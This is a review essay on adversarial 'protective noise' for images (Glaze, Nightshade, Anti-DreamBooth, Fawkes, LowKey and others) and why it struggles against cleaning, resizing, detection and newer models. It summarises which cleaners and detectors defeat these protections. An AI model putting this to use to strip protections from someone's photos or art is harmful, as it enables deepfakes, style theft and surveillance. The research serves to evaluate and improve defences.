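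JPEG compression and blurring also weakened protection against fine-tuning. In LoRA fine-tuning with a trained text encoder, compressing the faces protected by AdvDM lowered the FID from 425 to 130, and blurring them lowered it to 119, about the same as without protection. Computing the noise over many random transformations didn't help.

Most owners also have older, unprotected pictures online. Zhao and colleagues trained models on sets of faces of which 20% to 100% were protected. Both AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth became less effective as the protected share fell, and AdvDM did worse than Anti-DreamBooth when that share was small.

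In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues are much more optimistic about mixtures of protected and unprotected images. When artists could protect only a quarter of their work, 87% of the participants still rated the protection as successful. They argue that even a small shift in style can produce an incoherent blend that is useless to an imitator. This may be true of style but not of faces. However, Hönig and colleagues found weaknesses in the Glaze team's script, so it would be worth repeating the test with one that imitates better.

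Both tests also assume that the adversary trains on every available picture. Shan and colleagues note that 20 pictures can be enough to copy a style. If an artist has a few dozen older, unprotected works online, an adversary who could recognise the protected pictures could leave them out and still have enough to train on.

### Likeness after cleaning

Chen and colleagues tested face protection against an adversary who cleans the photographs before using DreamBooth. They compared Anti-DreamBooth with three successors. SimAC chooses the diffusion steps at which noise does the most harm, DisDiff disrupts the link between the prompt and the image, and HF-ADB puts stronger noise into fine detail. The researchers cleaned the photographs with DiffPure, GrIDPure and two ordinary smoothing filters that involve no machine learning.

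The table gives the similarity between the generated faces and the real person for the prompt used in training. Without protection or cleaning, the similarity was 0.69.

| Protection | Not cleaned | Filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

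The noise did more damage when the prompt had not been used in training. When the prompt asked for a portrait taken with a professional camera, 87% to 100% of generated images had no detectable face under Anti-DreamBooth, SimAC or DisDiff. Cleaning reduced this to 13% to 30%, compared with 13% for unprotected photographs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the protections survives cleaning. This is a little too strong for Anti-DreamBooth, which kept about half of its effect on similarity after the ordinary filters, although an adversary could use GrIDPure instead. The figures are for a single person, with 30 images for each prompt, so small differences are not meaningful. Chen and colleagues say they found the same pattern when they visually compared images of other people.

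They see some promise in HF-ADB because its noise was harder to remove. But it gave hardly any protection before or after cleaning, so the noise's durability is of no use to the image's owner. Shrinking a picture also removes noise in fine detail first.

### Regular patterns in the noise

According to the Glaze Project's explanatory page, the noise is hard to reverse-engineer partly because it is different for every artwork. To examine how much it differs, Martin and colleagues made four versions of each of nine pictures in various styles: the original, one with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They then traced how LightShed, the network that learns to estimate and subtract protective noise, responded to each version.

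In LightShed's internal representations, the versions of a picture stayed close together, so the picture's content mattered more than the protection. The noise varied between pictures, but it regularly followed each picture's structure and strengthened the directions and frequencies that were already dominant there. Applying both tools made the noise easier to detect, which matters for artists who hope that two layers protect better than one.

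LightShed's performance suggests that the regularity is real, although nine pictures are a small sample and a network built to find regular patterns is likely to emphasise them. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed recognised pictures protected with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. For Nightshade at least, an adversary with such a detector could train only on an artist's unprotected pictures.

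## Why defending by noise is structurally hard

Protective noise has failed against new encoders, ordinary resizing, generative cleaners and different training scripts. Each failure could be a flaw in one tool that a better tool would fix. Hönig and colleagues think the problem goes deeper, because the owner always has to act first. Together with points that other researchers have made, their case rests on five premises:

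1. The owner fixes the noise when releasing a picture and can't recall the copies.
2. The noise must hold against every pipeline (a combination of processing steps and a model) that an adversary might use, while the adversary needs only one that works.
3. The noise must stay nearly invisible.
4. A good image model can drop what people can't see without spoiling the picture.
5. The owner doesn't know what later models will be like, and they may remove more.

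Most of these reasons describe the owner's situation and are hard to dispute. The claim that a model can drop the noise is less certain, because it depends on what image models can do.

### The order of moves

In the threat model that Zhao and colleagues use, the owner fixes the noise before release, and the adversary then chooses how to clean and edit the picture. If $p(\delta; g, F)$ is the probability that the edit fails after processing g and with model F, the best protection the owner can guarantee is

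$$V(\mathcal{A}) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{(g,F)\in\mathcal{A}}\;p(\delta;\,g,F)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of pipelines available to the adversary. An owner who could see the pipeline first would face an easier problem, with the minimum outside the maximum:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\min_{(g,F)}\,p \;\le\; \min_{(g,F)}\,\max_{\delta}\,p$$

Whether the owner chooses the noise before or after the adversary chooses a pipeline can completely determine the outcome. Suppose there are two pipelines and two noise patterns, and each pattern always defeats a different pipeline and never the other. An owner who knows the adversary's pipeline can always win, but an owner who has to choose first can guarantee nothing. Choosing a pattern at random and keeping it secret would normally help in such a game, but here the adversary can try both pipelines on the same file and keep the better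 result.

The formula also implies that a new pipeline can lower the guarantee but never raise it. Open models stay available after their successors appear, so the protection fails if even one model happens to resist a particular noise pattern, even if later models are no more resistant to noise on average.

Owners can rarely replace the noise on a picture once it is public. A platform could recompute the noise on pictures it hosts, but not on copies that people have already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues add that a web archive may keep the old version after an artist uploads a better-protected one. How much this matters depends on how long the picture stays useful to an adversary. Noise that works for a year may be enough for a photograph whose misuse would cause harm only during an election campaign, but a portrait can be misused for much longer.

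The order of moves also explains why adversarial examples have been so hard to defend against in other settings. A company has to settle on a classifier's weights before releasing it, and an attacker can then compute a perturbation against those weights. Protective noise relies on the same weakness in neural networks, but its user has to publish the image before an opponent chooses how to process it.

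### Ten pipelines

Suppose the noise on a picture defeats each of ten pipelines with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then defeats all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An adversary who tries them all gets a usable edit about 65% of the time, although the protection would look excellent if tested on any one pipeline. To defeat all ten with probability 0.9, the noise would have to defeat each with probability of about 0.99. The adversary can also see which edits worked, while the owner gets no feedback.

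Real outcomes are not independent, because models share components and some pictures are difficult for any of them to edit. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that, with probability c, a single draw decides the outcome for every pipeline, and that otherwise the outcomes are independent. The correlation between any two outcomes is then c, and the probability of defeating all k pipelines is

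$$0.9\,c + (1-c)\,0.9^k$$

| Pipelines tried | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 89% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% | 84% |
| 50 | 1% | 45% | 81% |

If attempts are strongly correlated, an adversary gains little by trying more pipelines. Repeated attempts with the same model were clearly correlated when Grebe and colleagues tried five seeds. The success rate against VETO rose only to 7.3%, compared with about 16% if the attempts had been independent.

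Their tests on variants of FLUX.2 are also encouraging for owners. With the same protected files, 58 of 1,500 edits succeeded across the surrogate and four variants. Even if those 58 were all different edits, 242 of the 300 edits tried on each model, or 81%, failed on all five. The noise they computed jointly for FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit at 12/255 must also have stopped at least 90% of edits on both.

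But even when outcomes are correlated, the noise can't be more likely to defeat every pipeline than to defeat the most resistant one. At 4/255, a small crop was enough to restore nearly all edits of pictures protected with VETO. If the set of pipelines includes that crop, the owner can guarantee little more with noise than without it.

### What people can't see and models can drop

Owners partly decide how visible the noise can be. Grebe and colleagues suggest that owners could accept more visible noise on sensitive pictures, and their noise withstood ordinary processing quite well at 16/255. An owner could even blur a face completely, which would protect it but defeat the purpose of posting the portrait. The case against noise is therefore strongest for artists and photographers, whose pictures have to look good.

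Whether a model can remove the noise is harder to settle. No cleaner can undo every faint change to every image. With a budget of 8/255, 32 steps are enough to turn any picture into any other, with no pixel value changing by more than 8 in a step. A cleaner that undid all such changes would have to give the same output before and after each step, and so the same output for every picture.

A cleaner therefore has to estimate which faint differences belong to the picture. A computed pattern is much less likely to occur in a photograph than a slightly brighter sky. To survive, the noise would have to pass the cleaner as ordinary variation, stay invisible to people, and still disrupt the editor. Developers train editors on ordinary pictures, so editors should mostly handle ordinary variation. But 19% of Grebe and colleagues' edits on FLUX.2 failed without any protection. There may be noise that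 makes such failures more likely without looking unusual.

So far the tests mostly favour the adversary. Zhao and colleagues' cleaner removed nearly all the effect of six protections at 8/255, and in Pleimling and colleagues' tests the more capable image models generally preserved more of the picture. Grebe and colleagues report that VETO and DeContext both withstood cleaning with GrIDPure substantially less well than ordinary processing. But some adversaries still have to limit how much they clean an image, because cleaning risks altering the face.

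### The precedent from face recognition

Researchers had a similar argument about face recognition before protective noise for diffusion models existed. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wanted to stop companies from collecting people's photos online and training models to recognise them. Their tool changes a photo x so that its features resemble those of a different person's photo $x_T$:

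$$\min_{\delta}\;\text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<\rho$$

Here Φ is the network that turns a face into features, and ρ limits the visible change. A recogniser trained on the altered photos associates the wrong features with the person, so it should fail to recognise them in an ordinary photo from a street camera. Glaze later applied much the same idea to artistic style.

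Fawkes prevented recognition in every test photo on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ when the team computed the noise on a network trained to resist perturbations. With noise from an ordinary network, protection was still 100% on Microsoft's service but fell to 34% on Amazon's and zero on Face++. The tests used 82 photos of one of the researchers, 50 to train the services and 32 to test them.

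*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) tested the Amazon and Microsoft services on a much larger set of celebrity photos, in which 100 people used protection. The paper's tool, also called LowKey, pushes a photo's features away from their original values in four face-recognition networks at once. It does this for both a sharp and a blurred copy, so that the noise relies less on fine detail. The table gives the share of new photos that the service identified correctly on its first guess.

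| Protection | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes | 77.5% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 0.1% |

LowKey is one of the best examples of transfer to commercial systems. It used several surrogate models that performed a similar task to the target, and the target's developers had no reason to expect the noise. An image owner who had seen only these results could reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

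*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with many rounds, in which people keep posting photos and a company keeps collecting them. If the company later finds a training method that resists the old noise, it can apply the method to the old photos and ignore newer ones until it can handle their noise too. Faces change slowly enough for this to work. The paper cites research in which a recogniser trained on photos of a person at 20 could still recognise that person at 30.

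Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools against two kinds of company, using photos of 530 celebrities and repeating each test with 20 different people as the protected user. One kind of company knows about the tools and adapts. Because both tools were public, the researchers could run them on photos of 265 other people and train a recogniser to give the original and altered versions similar features. Before this training, the recogniser misidentified protected users in 55% to 77% of new photos, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, it recognised protected users as well as everybody else.

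The company doesn't need to look inside the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret random choices for each user might stop the company from training its recogniser to handle the noise, because training on one person's noise would then help little with another's. Neither tool made such choices, and the researchers leave the design of noise of this kind as an open problem.

The other kind of company knows nothing about the tools and waits for better models. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only on its own surrogate. The April 2021 version caused errors in every test on its new surrogate and transferred to several older recognisers, but it failed against MagFace and a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against the adapted CLIP.

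This part of the evidence is weaker than Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The tests therefore show that the noise failed on unfamiliar models, some of which already existed, not that it wore off over time. Adapting CLIP to faces in the usual way also destroyed most of its resistance to the noise. Averaging the adapted weights with the original ones restored much of that resistance, but a company with no interest in robustness might not have taken this step. Even with averaging, LowKey raised the error rate to 16%, about twice the rate without protection.

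In a separate experiment that tests the effect of time more directly, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed noise at 16/255 on four image classifiers available in 2015, then tried it on classifiers from the following years. The table shows the share of pictures that some of these models labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Year | Clean pictures | With noise from 2015 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
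| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | 2019 | 79% | 29% |
| ResNeSt-101 | 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The noise clearly became less effective over five years. It still lowered the best later model's performance by 26 percentage points, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues go too far in calling it nearly ineffective against later models. Progress was uneven, and the 2018 model resisted the noise better than two later ones in the table. But this doesn't help the owner, because an adversary can choose the most resistant model.

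Another test shows why a better tool can't make up for photos protected with an older one. When half of a person's photos had noise from the old version of Fawkes and half from the new one, the new version's own surrogate misidentified the person only 6% of the time, compared with 100% when all the photos had the new noise. A single unprotected photo also weakened protection significantly.

Two differences between face recognition and editing affect how far this precedent applies. An editing model is harder to protect against the noise because it has to reproduce much of the picture, while a recogniser only has to output a name and can learn to ignore fine detail. But somebody editing a photograph sees at once that the edit has failed and can try something else, while a company may not notice that its recogniser is confusing two people.

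### A lasting weakness in neural networks

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about protective noise. They expect trained networks to keep relying on faint patterns, which would give image owners a new opportunity to interfere with each new kind of model.

FLUX.2 is far more capable than the models PhotoGuard targeted, but VETO still disrupts it with a quarter of PhotoGuard's original perturbation budget. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that CLIP also remains vulnerable, and that someone could design new noise to defeat it and all the other recognisers they tested. Models trained on similar pictures may also share some weaknesses, which would explain why LowKey transferred so well.

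But a lasting weakness doesn't give the owner what the max-min problem requires. It means that for every model there is some noise that defeats it. The owner needs one pattern that defeats every model:

$$\forall F\;\exists\,\delta \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \exists\,\delta\;\forall F$$

If Zhang and colleagues are right, owners will always be able to protect new pictures against the models they know about, but pictures that are already online will keep their old noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and add that the adversary has unlimited attempts.

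### Raising the cost

Partial protection can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers stop promising complete prevention and instead measure how much extra data, computation and effort an adversary needs to overcome the noise. By this standard, a tool could succeed even if a determined adversary defeats it in every experiment.

How much the effort of removing the noise matters depends on who has to make it and how often. Someone who wants to harass a particular person may gladly spend an hour on one photograph. Shan and colleagues concede something similar about Fawkes, which they designed against mass tracking, not against a tracker who is after one individual. A company that collects millions of pictures has less reason to spend time on each one, but it can spread the cost of building a noise-removal tool over the whole collection.

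Such a company may not need to clean many pictures either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that found pictures protected by Fawkes or LowKey with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could clean only those, or discard them. Discarding them would suit an artist who only wants to stay out of the training data, but detection could harm someone trying to avoid surveillance, because the authorities might take an interest in people who use such tools.

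Adding protective noise also takes the owner computing time and reduces the image's visible quality. A fair measure would compare this burden with the extra work the noise creates for the adversary, which seems likely to shrink as general-purpose image models get better at removing the noise.

### People who make no effort

Many people who misuse pictures probably don't try to remove protective noise. They open a familiar app, type an instruction and give up if the result looks bad. Tests with adaptive adversaries are weak evidence of how well noise would stop these people, and noise that stopped most of them could prevent a lot of harm.

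However, a user who makes no effort to remove the noise may still not use the owner's surrogate model. Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary user may happen to choose a different editor, and that its normal processing may weaken the noise without the user knowing it was there. Protection therefore depends on how well the noise works in popular apps at their default settings, on files from popular platforms.

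Suppose that 80% of misusers make no effort to remove the noise, and that the noise stops 90% of them but only 10% of the others. It then stops 74% of misuse overall. If resizing and an unfamiliar encoder reduce that 90% to 20%, the overall figure falls to 18%. The share of misusers who make no effort is unknown, but the result depends at least as much on how the noise performs in ordinary use. Image owners could therefore gain more from noise that survives a crop and works on the most popular editor than from noise that resists a specialised cleaner.

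### Covering a wide range

The guarantee may also fall slowly as the range of pipelines grows. For resizing, Guo and colleagues proved an upper limit on worst-case protection that falls only with the logarithm of the range of sizes. Widening the range from a factor of 4 to a factor of 16 halves this limit. In the example with independent pipelines, by contrast, going from 10 pipelines to 50 reduces the owner's chance from 35% to under 1%.

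This is a good reason not to assume that every new requirement makes protection impossible. But even if the upper limit on protection falls slowly, actual protection may be far below it. Resizing is also unusually predictable, since the owner knows in advance what each size does to a wave. The theorem doesn't cover a model that detects the noise as unnatural and redraws the picture.

### Proof, induction and possible refutation

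Only part of the case against protective noise is mathematically certain. The owner's guaranteed protection can't exceed what the noise provides against the pipeline it disrupts least, and it can't rise when the adversary gains a new pipeline. The owner also can't do better by moving first than by moving second. These limits hold for any kind of noise, but they are consistent with a guarantee of 95% or of zero. A theorem by Guo and colleagues gives a more specific limit, but it relies on simplifying assumptions about the encoder.

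The claim that a model able to preserve a picture must also be able to remove faint noise from it is an inference from the tools that researchers have broken. No theorem proves it. Hönig and colleagues strengthen the inference by noting that their most successful methods used techniques older than the protections they defeated. But most of the broken tools targeted Stable Diffusion, and few of their designers computed the noise to withstand a strong cleaner. The attempts to do so had technical problems. The failures of these weak tools are therefore only moderate evidence about what the best possible tool could do.

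The claim about later models is also inductive. Evidence from face recognition and from the classifiers of 2015 to 2020 supports it, but protective noise for current editors is too recent for a comparable test. Researchers could start one now by publishing a fixed set of pictures protected with the best available noise, along with the tool and the unprotected originals. Other teams would then try to edit the protected pictures with each new generation of models and cleaners.

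The case against noise would be seriously weakened if most edits to protected images still failed after several years, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and adversaries who had trained on the protection tool's output. The failure rate would also have to be well above that for unprotected originals put through the same cleaning. A mathematical result could also refute the claim, for instance by showing that any model accurate enough to edit a picture must respond to some faint pattern that no cleaner can remove without visible damage.

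### Help from the model's provider

Some defences avoid part of the problem by changing the editing model. *GuardDoor* (2025) proposes protective backdoors against malicious editing, where a backdoor is a response that a developer trains a model to give to a particular trigger. *VisiLock* (2026) builds authorisation into editors that follow written instructions. According to Grebe and colleagues, both need the provider to train the mechanism into the model.

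If a model's provider cooperates, the defender does not have to exploit an accidental weakness in an unknown model. The provider could also train its later models to respond to the same trigger, so that they would not threaten pictures that already carry it. An adversary might still be able to remove the trigger from a picture. An editor that refused to work on any picture without authorisation would avoid this problem too, because there would be no trigger to remove.

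Mirage adds noise that triggers a service's existing moderation, so the provider doesn't have to retrain anything. The protection may work even if the editor is highly resistant to noise. But the owner still has to commit to the noise first, the noise has to survive processing, and the provider can change its moderation at any time. The provider may have a reason to do so, since the same noise would block edits that the owner wants.

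All three defences work only if the adversary uses a model or service that has the safeguard, so none of them stops someone who runs an unrestricted editor on their own computer.
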